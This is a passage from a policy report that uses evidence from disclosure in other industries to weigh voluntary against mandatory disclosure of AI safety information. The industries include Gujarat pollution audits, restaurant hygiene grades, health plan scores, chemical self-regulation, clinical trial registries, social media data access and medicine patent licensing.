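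Jin and colleagues found that unravelling was incomplete, with senders revealing favourable information and withholding unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence. Senders seem to have understood this, since how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

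An invented example shows why feedback matters. Suppose senders have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, equally common, and receivers guess 2.5 whenever a sender stays silent. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then do better by staying silent. Their average score is 1.5, so receivers overestimate them by one point on average. If receivers saw the hidden scores after every round, they would eventually lower their guess to 1.5. A sender with a 2 would then do better by revealing it, leaving only those with a 1 silent. Without feedback, receivers might keep guessing 2.5 indefinitely.

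People who read system cards rarely get such feedback about the most serious dangers. If a developer leaves out the results of a test of whether its model can help with biological weapons, and nobody attempts an attack with the model, readers never learn whether the missing result was good or bad. They may even take the absence of an attack as a sign that the result was good. Specialists who compare many system cards, or who later test the same models themselves, should be harder to mislead than ordinary customers.

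A disclosure law that only requires developers to state whether they ran a test may not be enough to restart unravelling. Receivers in this game already knew that the sender had information, and senders still gained by withholding it. If readers of system cards are similarly trusting, some developers would admit to running a test but withhold the score. A law that required developers to disclose the score wouldn't rely on readers being suspicious.

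### Auditors chosen by the factory

Publishing a score is useful only if the score is accurate. Outside auditors are supposed to check this, but in many industries the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. A court had required the state's more heavily polluting factories to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each factory hired a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the factory and the regulator. The system had strong formal safeguards, since the regulator could bar dishonest auditors and no firm could audit the same factory for more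 than three years in a row.

Many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements. Factories under this arrangement reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000.

The two-year trial covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new arrangement and left the rest under the old one. They made four changes:

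- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

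The researchers also had readings repeated at some factories under the old arrangement, and found that auditors there often reported false results. For suspended particulate matter, a common air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

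The new arrangement reduced these false readings by about 80%, but for particulate matter, 39% of auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories that hadn't chosen them. This suggests that the difference in reporting came from the change in incentives rather than from the new arrangement attracting more honest firms.

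Factories also polluted less once their auditors reported more accurately. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement. A few extremely dirty factories under the old arrangement account for part of that difference. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories also had poor records and high levels of other pollutants.

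The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. The penalties probably explain why. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Factories slightly above the limit therefore had little reason to fear an honest report. An honest report on an AI model might similarly change little unless customers or a regulator would act on it.

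The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution under the new arrangement rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes support one another. For example, if factories can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone repeats a fifth of the readings.

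An AI developer that hires its own evaluator resembles a factory under the old arrangement. Even an evaluator whose pay doesn't depend on its results may hope that the company will hire it again. AI evaluators may falsify their findings less often than the auditors in Gujarat did, because there are fewer of them and some publish under their own names, so a false report could do more damage to their reputations. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may work better in markets with few auditors, but add that recent American experience suggests it isn't enough without a regulator.

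The Gujarat trial is much better evidence about how to design a legal duty than about whether companies would volunteer. The law already required audits, and a factory that refused one risked closure. Still, about three in ten factories submitted no report in a given year, some because they had shut down or disputed that the rule applied to them. The new arrangement didn't significantly change that share. An AI developer with no such duty could refuse any evaluator it hadn't chosen.

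Repeating an evaluator's work would also be harder in AI. Engineers who measure the same chimney in the same way should get similar readings if the factory's emissions haven't changed, but two AI evaluators can honestly reach different results because one tried harder to make the model succeed at dangerous tasks, or because the developer updated the model between tests. For a fair comparison, the second evaluator would need access to the same version of the model and a detailed record of how the first one tested it.

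## Industries where disclosure was voluntary and then required

The Gujarat trial couldn't show what factories would have disclosed by choice. Other industries allow a comparison of voluntary and required disclosure, either because companies disclosed voluntarily before a stricter rule applied or because a rule covered only some of them. This evidence is harder to interpret than an experiment because new rules often follow a scandal, which can change how companies behave even without a new rule.

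### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county government voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but restaurants didn't have to show customers the results. Under the new system, a score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C.

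Cities in the county could decide whether to adopt the rule, and many took months. Where a city hadn't adopted it, inspectors still issued the cards, but restaurants chose whether to display them. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie used the delay to compare required and optional posting at 13,544 restaurants.

Restaurants' average scores rose by an estimated 4.40 points (5.3%) when posting was required and 3.25 points (3.9%) when it was optional, so the improvement under optional posting was about three-quarters as large.

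Jin and Leslie warn against reading much into this similarity. Most cities adopted the rule within the year, so restaurants that still had a choice may have cleaned up because they expected disclosure to become mandatory. Lenient inspectors probably account for some of the rise in scores too. Scores bunched at exactly 90 under both voluntary and mandatory disclosure, most likely because inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A.

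The cards also affected sales. Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue didn't change with its hygiene score. Under required posting, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Under optional posting, revenue rose by 3.3% at restaurants with an A, and those with a B or C didn't do significantly worse.

Jin and Leslie suggest an explanation similar to Dye's model, in which firms with bad news hide among firms that have no news. Media coverage had stressed that posting was compulsory, so diners who saw no card may have assumed that the inspector hadn't come yet, which would have let a restaurant with a B withhold its card and pass for an A.

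The study's best-known result, a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness under required posting, is now doubtful. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used many more years of data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the cards were introduced. Admissions then fell across southern California, and applying the original method to southern counties that never changed their grading produces the same "effect".

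In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles fell compared with the rest of California, but reported that the fall wasn't significant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the cards may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. That is possible, but the end of the outbreak would produce the same pattern. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

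For most restaurants in Los Angeles, displaying a hygiene grade was voluntary for only months. It has been voluntary for food businesses in England since 2010, when the Food Standards Agency launched a scheme that rates hygiene from 0 to 5. Businesses in Wales have had to display their ratings since 2013, and those in Northern Ireland since 2016. In late 2025 the agency sent mystery shoppers to 1,336 businesses. The shoppers saw a rating sticker at 95% of those in Wales, 92% in Northern Ireland and 70% in England.

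The difference is much larger among businesses with low ratings. The shoppers also visited 413 English businesses rated 0, 1 or 2. Only 71 displayed a sticker, and only one of those stickers showed the current rating. Most of the others appeared to date from an earlier inspection. In an older and much smaller audit reported by Food Safety Magazine, 17 of 20 businesses rated below 3 in Wales displayed a sticker, compared with 6 of 22 in England.

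In a telephone survey for the Food Standards Agency, 86% of English businesses said they displayed their rating, but the shoppers found it displayed at 70%.

Requiring businesses to display their ratings doesn't guarantee cleaner kitchens, and a high display rate is not evidence of high quality. In the same survey, 71% of Welsh businesses had the top rating, compared with an average of 77% across the three countries. This doesn't show that the law failed, because the countries may differ in other ways.

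A business's failure to disclose can also be hard to interpret, because good businesses sometimes choose not to. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, began asking restaurants at the start of each inspection whether they wanted a letter grade posted online. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that restaurants agreed in only 58% of inspections, although the county published the detailed results either way. Of those that declined, 49% would have received an A.

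Among restaurants that qualified for an A, the cleaner ones were less likely to take part. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants opted out to distinguish themselves from middling ones that were eager to show a grade. A well-regarded AI developer might similarly see little to gain from publishing a test that a less trusted rival would advertise. Readers would then be wrong to assume that every missing result is a bad one, which makes unravelling less likely.

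These restaurants had an easier decision than an AI developer has. Officials inspected all of them using a standard method, and each restaurant decided only whether to show its grade. A developer that supplies evaluations voluntarily also decides whether to run the test, how much effort to put into it and how to describe the result.

### Health plans that chose whether to publish

In the 1990s, critics accused American health maintenance organizations (HMOs) of providing poor service. HMOs are insurers that generally cover care only from their own network of doctors. From 1991, health plans could choose to apply for accreditation from the National Committee for Quality Assurance, a non-profit that checked whether their management met its standards. The committee published the results, including refusals.

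Plans paid $10,000 to apply and spent another $20,000 to $90,000 on preparation. Jin reports in *Competition and disclosure incentives* that 36% of plans had applied by the end of 1998. These were mostly larger plans and covered 69% of HMO patients. The committee also collected standard measures of care, such as how many women had been screened for breast cancer. Taking part was free, but only about 30% of plans released their figures each year from 1996 to 1998.

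In data on 901 plans, Jin found that places with more plans tended to get their first applicant sooner and were more likely to have at least one. But they were less likely to have every plan apply, and a smaller share applied overall. Each additional competitor made a plan about 10% less likely to apply. These results only partly support the common intuition that competition makes companies more open because customers can leave those that aren't.

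Jin's explanation is that plans used accreditation to stand out. If three of ten plans in a county already have it, a fourth would gain less from it than the first did, and might do better by offering something different, such as a lower price. One contribution can similarly discourage the next in Cornes and Sandler's model.

These results are correlations. Plans that intended to disclose may have preferred to enter areas with few rivals, and Jin didn't try to model that decision. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that having more AI developers would make all of them more open. A few might advertise their safety reports while the rest competed on price or speed.

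Health plans that published their quality-of-care scores often stopped. *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure* (McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2002) followed 329 plans that released their scores in 1997. The next year, 161 of them (49%) stopped releasing scores. Of the 292 plans that published in 1998, 23% stopped in 1999.

Plans with poor scores were more likely to withdraw. After the first year, the odds of withdrawing were 3.6 times as high for plans in the bottom third for quality as for those in the top third, and after the second year they were 5.7 times as high. The differences in quality were large. In the top third of plans for immunisation, an average of 74.7% of 13-year-olds had received all recommended vaccinations, compared with 32.4% in the bottom third.

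The cost of collecting data can't explain most of the withdrawals, because just over half of the plans that withdrew still sent their scores to the committee but didn't allow it to publish them. For some years a plan could do this and remain fully eligible for accreditation. McCormick and colleagues had no direct evidence of executives' reasons, but they think many feared another low score.

Withdrawals also distort published averages. If three plans score 40, 60 and 80, their average is 60. If the lowest-scoring plan withdraws, the published average rises to 70 even though no patient gets better care. The same could happen to an industry-wide average of AI safety scores if developers could stop reporting after a bad year.

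In *Competition and health plan performance*, Scanlon, Swaminathan and colleagues (2005) found that health plans that published their data performed significantly better than those that didn't, on both clinical measures and patient surveys. Publication may have led plans to improve, or better plans may have been more willing to publish.

The law already required health plans with patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, to publish their scores. McCormick and colleagues wanted to extend this requirement to every plan. Their study shows how voluntary publication failed, but it doesn't measure how much better mandatory publication worked. They also acknowledge that patients and employers made little use of the available scores.

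### Chemical companies that assessed themselves

In 1989 the American chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme to improve its members' environmental and safety performance. Public opinion of the industry had worsened after several accidents, especially the 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Polls suggested that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies shared the blame, much as in Tirole's model of group reputation.

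Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes of practice. The codes required certain procedures and specialist staff but didn't set how far a company had to cut its pollution. Each company assessed its own progress each year and reported it to the association, which had never expelled a member for falling short. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist" (quoted in King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*).

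King and Lenox compared members with non-members among roughly 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with what would be expected from a plant of its size and type. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. This fits the idea that some joined to protect themselves from criticism, although large and well-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation, were also more likely to join.

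Members didn't improve faster than non-members. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme showed no benefit than that it did harm.

The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. A member of Responsible Care could therefore have truthfully reported progress under the programme, and only a comparison with non-members would have shown that the programme might not have contributed. Progress that AI developers report under shared commitments needs a similar comparison.

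Other explanations are possible. Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990 while members did not, so the programme may also have worked indirectly by drawing critics' attention to companies outside it.

King and Lenox could make these comparisons only because the law required manufacturers that used more than certain amounts of listed chemicals to report their toxic emissions every year. They note that a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries.

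Researchers have contrasted Responsible Care with a body that American nuclear power companies set up to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who studied that body, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It covered fewer companies than Responsible Care, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also call on the government's nuclear regulator, and twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

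Responsible Care later added outside checks. In 2002 the programme's managers responded to criticism of its record by citing a new management system and a security programme with "third-party verification", according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member had to be certified by an independent auditor.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Certification may still have had a small effect, which can be hard to detect, especially for rare events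 such as accidents.

The disappointing results may be due to what the auditors checked. In an earlier draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) write that certification required a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but not to meet any particular emissions level. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, had to measure the pollution itself. Similarly, an audit of whether an AI developer follows its own safety policy provides little information about its models if the policy's requirements are weak.

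Laws and regulations also came to cover more of the programme's original activities, rising from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, according to figures in the same draft. Members therefore had less left to do voluntarily by the time audits began.

King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and on clear, impartial checks of whether members comply. Responsible Care added such checks, but the later studies suggest the checks were not enough by themselves.

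### Results of clinical trials

Drug companies and universities have often not published trials that had poor results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with files at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which sees trial results when it decides whether to approve a drug. Researchers had published 37 of the 38 antidepressant trials that the FDA judged positive. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, they had published only 3 as such, published 11 as if they had succeeded, and left 22 unpublished.

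Medical journals made the first effective change in 2005, when a group of leading journals began refusing to publish trials that hadn't appeared in a public register from the start. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American register, rose from about 13,000 to 23,000, even though no law had changed. Registration revealed that a trial existed, so outsiders could at least see when its results were missing.

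A 2007 American law required the organisations responsible for many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) examined about 13,000 trials that the law probably covered. Only 13% had results posted within a year, and 38% had them posted at any point in the five-year study period.

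Regulators clarified the duty in rules that took effect in 2017. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, then checked 4,209 trials with results due and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Both rates are higher than the earlier figures, but the two studies selected trials differently, so the new rules may not account for the whole difference.

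European rules also required sponsors to report the results of most trials within a year. Goldacre and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, found results for 49.5% of the 7,274 trials whose results were due. Companies had reported 68% of theirs, while universities and other non-commercial organisations had reported only 11%. This gap is surprising if the main obstacle to reporting is the commercial harm from a bad result. Large companies run many trials and can employ staff to file the reports, whereas a university may leave the job to a researcher who has moved on to other work.

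The American law allowed fines of $10,000 a day, a sum that has since risen with inflation. But the FDA did not send its first formal notice of non-compliance until April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed, and it had fined no one by then. For most of that time, an organisation that missed the deadline ran little risk of being penalised by the regulator.

The duty to report was still useful, because it set a date after which anyone could count the missing results. Researchers could name the organisations that hadn't reported, which they couldn't easily have done when publication was voluntary. A law that requires AI developers to publish test results could have the same benefit even with weak penalties, if outsiders know which models it covers and when each report is due.

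### Researchers' access to social media data

A social media company can let outsiders study its platform and later stop allowing it. Of the five cases, this is the closest to a safety interface at an AI company. In both, outsiders rely on a channel that the company builds and runs, and they may use it to publish findings that embarrass the company.

CrowdTangle was a tool for tracking how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both platforms, bought it in 2016 and let many journalists and researchers use it for free. They used it to follow false rumours and show which political pages attracted the most attention. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024 and offered a replacement, the Meta Content Library, but researchers had to apply for access and most news organisations didn't qualify.

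X, formerly Twitter, used to let academics download large numbers of posts for free. It ended free access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, and its packages for heavy users reportedly started at $42,000 a month. In a survey for Reuters that year, researchers reported more than 100 projects that they had cancelled, paused or moved to another platform.

The European Union had by then passed the Digital Services Act, which limits this freedom. Article 40 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data. Since October 2025, national regulators have also been able to require platforms to share non-public data with researchers the regulators have approved. A platform that breaks the law can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

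The Act didn't prevent Meta from closing CrowdTangle. In April 2024 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, opened an investigation into Meta that covered its plan to close the tool without an adequate replacement. With European elections due that June, Meta temporarily added election dashboards to CrowdTangle, but then closed it as planned. The Act gives researchers a right to data but doesn't oblige companies to keep the particular tools researchers rely on.

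Enforcement took longer. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In December 2025, almost three years after X ended free access, the Commission fined the company €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including its failure to give researchers proper access.

A three-year wait for data is a bigger problem for someone tracking false claims during an election, who needs it before the vote, than for a historian studying an old campaign. Researchers who test AI models face the same problem, since a developer may have replaced a model several times before a regulator decides whether the developer should have given them access.

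### What separated dependable supply from the rest

The five cases differ in what disclosure cost, how competition affected it, who used the information and what happened to companies that kept silent.

| Case | Main cost of disclosing | Role of competition | Main audience | Consequence of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Lost sales after a poor grade | Diners could easily go elsewhere | Customers at the door | A legal duty within months in most Los Angeles cities; none in England |
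| Health plan scores | Data collection, and embarrassment over a low score | More rivals went with less disclosure | Employers and patients, who made little use of scores | None for most plans |
| Responsible Care | Cutting pollution | Companies could benefit from others' efforts | A public that couldn't tell companies apart | No expulsions |
| Clinical trial results | Staff time, and lost sales after a bad result | A bad result could help rival drugs | Doctors and researchers | Refusal by journals; fines in law but rarely a threat in practice |
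| Social media data | Running the tool, and critical research | Access attracted few users or advertisers | Researchers and journalists | None at first; later a large fine for X |

Expense was often a smaller obstacle to disclosure than the risk of embarrassment. Health plans could publish their scores without paying a fee, yet many that had already collected them kept them private. Subsidies or free software would help an AI developer that can't afford a test, but would do little to encourage disclosure by one that expects an embarrassing result. The universities that failed to report trials are a partial exception, because practical help might have substantially improved their reporting.

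Competition helped when customers could see and compare quality while choosing. A diner can read a grade on the door and walk to the next restaurant. Health plan scores were harder to understand, and many employees were offered only one plan. When researchers lost access to a social media platform, its users had an even weaker reason to leave. Most customers of an AI company would likewise have little reason to leave if it closed a research programme, so the company should expect to lose little business.

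Voluntary disclosure came closest to matching mandatory disclosure among Los Angeles restaurants, where optional posting of hygiene grades was associated with about three-quarters of the improvement in scores seen under mandatory posting. Inspectors graded every restaurant in the same format, customers cared about the grade, and a law requiring restaurants to post it was on its way. Food businesses in England receive the same kind of rating but have no legal duty to show it, and those with the worst ratings almost never display their current one. The comparison isn't exact, because one study measured hygiene and the other measured display. But it suggests that even when the overall rate of voluntary disclosure is high, the companies outsiders most need to know about can disclose almost nothing.

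Voluntary arrangements also worked when someone outside the group could impose a real penalty. The journals could refuse a paper, and the nuclear industry's inspectors could turn to a regulator that could shut a plant. Governments have similar power over drug companies when they can license a patented medicine without the owner's consent. At first, no outsider could penalize members of Responsible Care, and they did no better than companies that had not joined.

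Legal requirements did not guarantee disclosure either. More than a third of the American trials in the 2020 study had no results on the register, and X went years without a fine. By contrast, nearly all Welsh restaurants obey the rule on stickers, which is simple, and anyone outside can see whether a restaurant has complied. It is about as easy to check whether an AI developer has published a system card, but much harder to check whether it tested the model properly or gave researchers useful access. A law requiring proper testing and useful access would need inspectors who can look inside the company.

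## Voluntary and compulsory licensing of medicines

When Meta closed CrowdTangle, researchers couldn't build a replacement without Meta's data. A drug company that refuses to supply a country at an affordable price has less control, because the government can let another manufacturer copy the medicine without the company's consent. Companies also permit copies voluntarily, mostly for sale in poorer countries. Medicines are therefore a test of voluntary supply when governments have an alternative.

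### Patents and the two kinds of licence

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention, normally for 20 years from the application. Each country grants its own patents, so a manufacturer may be able to sell a copy in one country but not in another. The World Trade Organization's 1995 agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, requires member countries to grant patents on medicines, though the least developed countries are exempt until at least 2033.

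When a medicine's owner has no competitors, it can charge far more than the medicine costs to make. In *Pathways to ensure universal and affordable access to hepatitis C treatment*, Douglass, Pedrana and colleagues (2018) cite an estimate that a 12-week course of sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug from the American company Gilead, costs $47 to make. In 2013 the price of a course ranged from $900 in Egypt to $95,000 in the United States. Drug companies reply that high prices pay for research, including on the many drugs that never reach the market.

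A voluntary licence is permission from a patent holder for others to make its product. It specifies which manufacturers may sell copies, known as generics, and in which countries. It may also require them to pay a royalty, which is a share of the sales.

A compulsory licence is a government's permission to make a patented product without the patent holder's consent. TRIPS allows this on various grounds, including unaffordable prices. In one common version, the government uses the patent only to supply its own hospitals and clinics.

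Compulsory licences can reduce prices sharply. *TRIPS to Where?* (Mermelstein and Stevens, 2021) cites a review of 24 compulsory licences from 2003 to 2012, after which prices fell by 66% to 74%. But governments rarely go through with them. Only three succeeded between 2016 and the outbreak of Covid-19, and two of those were in Germany and Russia.

One reason governments hesitate to issue compulsory licences is pressure from the countries where drug companies are based. *Global mechanisms to improve affordability of high-priced medicines* (Jenei, 2026) reports that the Swiss and American governments warned Colombia of consequences for trade and investment when it considered a compulsory licence for the leukaemia drug imatinib. Campaigners think governments overestimate this danger. *Malaysia Inclusion In Gilead Voluntary Licence* (Rahman, 2017) points out that the United States withdrew trade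 preferences from two Thai products after Thailand issued compulsory licences, but extended them to eight others in the same year. Even so, companies know that a government that fears retaliation is less likely to issue a licence.

### What the Medicines Patent Pool changed

The Medicines Patent Pool negotiates voluntary licences that many generic makers can use. Unitaid, a global health agency, founded it in 2010, at first only for HIV drugs. The Pool consults the World Health Organization (WHO) and other experts to list the drugs it most wants to license, then approaches the companies that own the patents. If a company agrees, the Pool invites generic makers to apply and licenses those that meet its standards. More than 60% of its licences are free of royalties. Royalties on the rest are typically 5% of sales.

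Licensing through the Medicines Patent Pool saves a patent holder from negotiating with each manufacturer, but the patent holder can still refuse. *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2020) studied 83 products on the Pool's 2010 list and found that only 38.5% eventually entered the Pool.

Galasso and Schankerman compared changes in licensing for drugs and countries that entered the Pool with changes for those that didn't, using data on 173 products in 129 countries from 2005 to 2018. Entering the Pool made it 66 percentage points more likely that at least one generic maker had a licence. The Pool might have picked drugs that companies were about to license anyway, so Galasso and Schankerman repeated the comparison using only drugs from the 2010 list, including those for which negotiations had failed. They still found an increase of 60 points.

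By one estimate, a drug's entry into the Medicines Patent Pool raised the chance of a licence from 11% to 84%, but the chance that a licensed generic maker launched the drug in a given country rose only from 7% to 10%.

The main explanation is that the Pool licenses many countries together, sometimes more than 100. Suppose a generic maker gets a free licence for both Kenya and Fiji. It expects to earn $3 million in Kenya and $200,000 in Fiji, and launching the drug costs $500,000 in each. It launches only in Kenya, so Fiji counts as licensed even though nobody there can buy the generic.

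Patients may even have fewer sellers at first. Patent holders became less active in countries that entered the Pool, while generic makers took years to arrive. The HIV drug dolutegravir entered in April 2014. Two generic makers that signed up within months shipped nothing to developing countries before spring 2017. In the first four years after a drug entered, the chance that any company was selling it in a given country fell by about 5 percentage points. After that, the quantity sold was about 61% higher while revenue hardly changed, which implies lower prices.

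The sales data covered only 32 countries and left out most of sub-Saharan Africa, where many of the Pool's drugs go. *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool* (Wang, 2019) used a similar method with records of public drug purchases. Wang reports in The Conversation that the Pool increased generics' share of the drugs supplied to low- and middle-income countries by 7%. Generic makers had previously supplied a smaller share outside sub-Saharan Africa, and the increase was larger there.

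Wang also found that companies outside the Pool ran more trials of drug combinations that included the Pool's compounds, while participating patent holders shifted towards developing new compounds. This is some evidence against the worry that sharing patents discourages innovation, at least when the sharing is voluntary and confined to poorer markets.

Estimates of the Pool's total value vary widely. Erickson (2018), in *Research Synthesis*, summarises a projection that the Pool's HIV licences would save $2.3 billion by 2028, or $43 for every dollar spent on the Pool. Galasso and Schankerman object that this projection assumes an effect in every country the licences cover. They roughly estimate a gain of $27 million from 2010 to 2018, which they call an extreme lower bound because it leaves out most of the countries and drugs. The Pool's operating costs from 2010 to 2015 were $22.9 million,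 so it probably paid for itself even by their estimate.

### The business case and the excluded countries

The Medicines Patent Pool has tried to persuade companies that licensing is good business. It produced the study *Voluntary Licensing* (2024) with Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. The Canadian government and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) paid for the study, and two drug industry federations had seats on its advisory board. Its stated aim was to demonstrate the value of voluntary licensing, so it is closer to advocacy than to an independent evaluation.

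The consultants examined sales of diabetes, cancer and heart drugs in 22 low- and middle-income countries. Copies accounted for only 11% of sales by value but reached 576 million patients a year, compared with 152 million for the original brands. The consultants estimated that licensing could raise a company's revenue in upper-middle-income countries by 2% to 17%, and that using the Pool could save $10 million a year in managing contracts for one product. The Pool's director, Charles Gore, concedes in the foreword that licensing doesn't offer huge commercial returns.

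The patient numbers are weak evidence for voluntary licences, because the copies include drugs whose patents have expired and drugs made under compulsory licences. The sample includes atorvastatin, for example, a cholesterol pill that lost its main patent protection more than a decade ago. The figures do show that cheap copies reach many people, whatever their legal basis. They also imply that the original brands earned roughly 30 times as much per patient, which helps explain why companies protect their more lucrative markets.

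Companies most often leave upper-middle-income countries, where the consultants expect the extra revenue, out of their licences. Galasso and Schankerman looked at countries whose income per person was within $500 of the World Bank's threshold for that group. The Pool's licences covered 56% of the possible combinations of drug and country just below the threshold, but only 18% just above it. The countries on either side had similar populations, HIV rates and health spending, so medical need can't easily explain the difference. Executives at the Pool said companies often use the threshold to decide which countries to include.

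Critics object most to these exclusions. Mermelstein and Stevens note that the Pool's licences have excluded Thailand and Malaysia despite high rates of HIV or hepatitis C. Jenei adds that some voluntary licences limit the number of manufacturers, which weakens competition. Some licences also come late in the patent's term. Novartis licensed the leukaemia drug nilotinib to the Pool in October 2022, and its patent was due to expire the following July.

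A licence also achieves little if nobody registers the drug with a country's regulator, a problem that *Highlights from the 3rd international HIV/viral hepatitis Co-infection meeting* describes for hepatitis C. The Pool's licences often let generic makers sell outside the listed countries wherever no patent prevents it. Executives at the Pool told Galasso and Schankerman that many private licences lack this advantage.

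### Hepatitis C and Malaysia's licence

Gilead began licensing sofosbuvir in September 2014, less than a year after its American approval. According to Fierce Pharma's *Gilead announces generic licensing agreements to increase access to hepatitis C treatments* (2014), seven Indian companies could sell copies in 91 developing countries, where 54% of all people infected with hepatitis C lived. The companies set their own prices and paid Gilead a royalty.

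Gilead therefore allowed generic competition for more than half of the world's patients while keeping the countries that paid most to itself. In 2017 it still earned $9.1 billion from this class of drugs. The licence excluded Brazil, China, Morocco and Thailand, all middle-income countries with many infected people, and it also excluded Malaysia.

About 450,000 people in Malaysia had hepatitis C. According to Rahman, who had lobbied the government for a compulsory licence, Gilead was reportedly unwilling to charge less than $12,000 per course. The health ministry hoped to buy a generic for about $237.

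Malaysia is the standard example of a threat leading to a voluntary licence, so the order of events matters. Most of the dates below come from the Ministry of Health Malaysia's *The Journey of Government Use Licences on Hepatitis C* (2019).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | The health ministry begins discussions with the patent office |
| May 2016 | The ministry holds its first price negotiation with Gilead |
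| November 2016 | The health and domestic trade ministries agree to pursue a compulsory licence |
| February 2017 | The health ministry submits a paper on the licence to the Cabinet |
| August 2017 (day not recorded) | The Cabinet approves the licence |
| 22 August 2017 | Gilead writes to the health minister, proposing to add Malaysia to its voluntary licence |
| 23 or 24 August 2017 | Gilead announces that it is adding Malaysia, Thailand, Ukraine and Belarus |
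| 20 September 2017 | The Malaysian government publicly confirms the compulsory licence |
| 2 October 2017 | Gilead informs the prime minister that its voluntary licence now includes Malaysia |
| 15 October 2017 | The compulsory licence takes effect for three years |
| March 2018 | Generic sofosbuvir is available at 21 public hospitals |

The ministry says it took its paper to the Cabinet early in the year, and Rahman, writing in August, agrees, but the Malay Mail (2017) reported that it did so in August. Gilead made its offer four weeks before the government confirmed the licence and almost eight weeks before the licence took effect, although Douglass and colleagues describe the company as responding after Malaysia had issued it.

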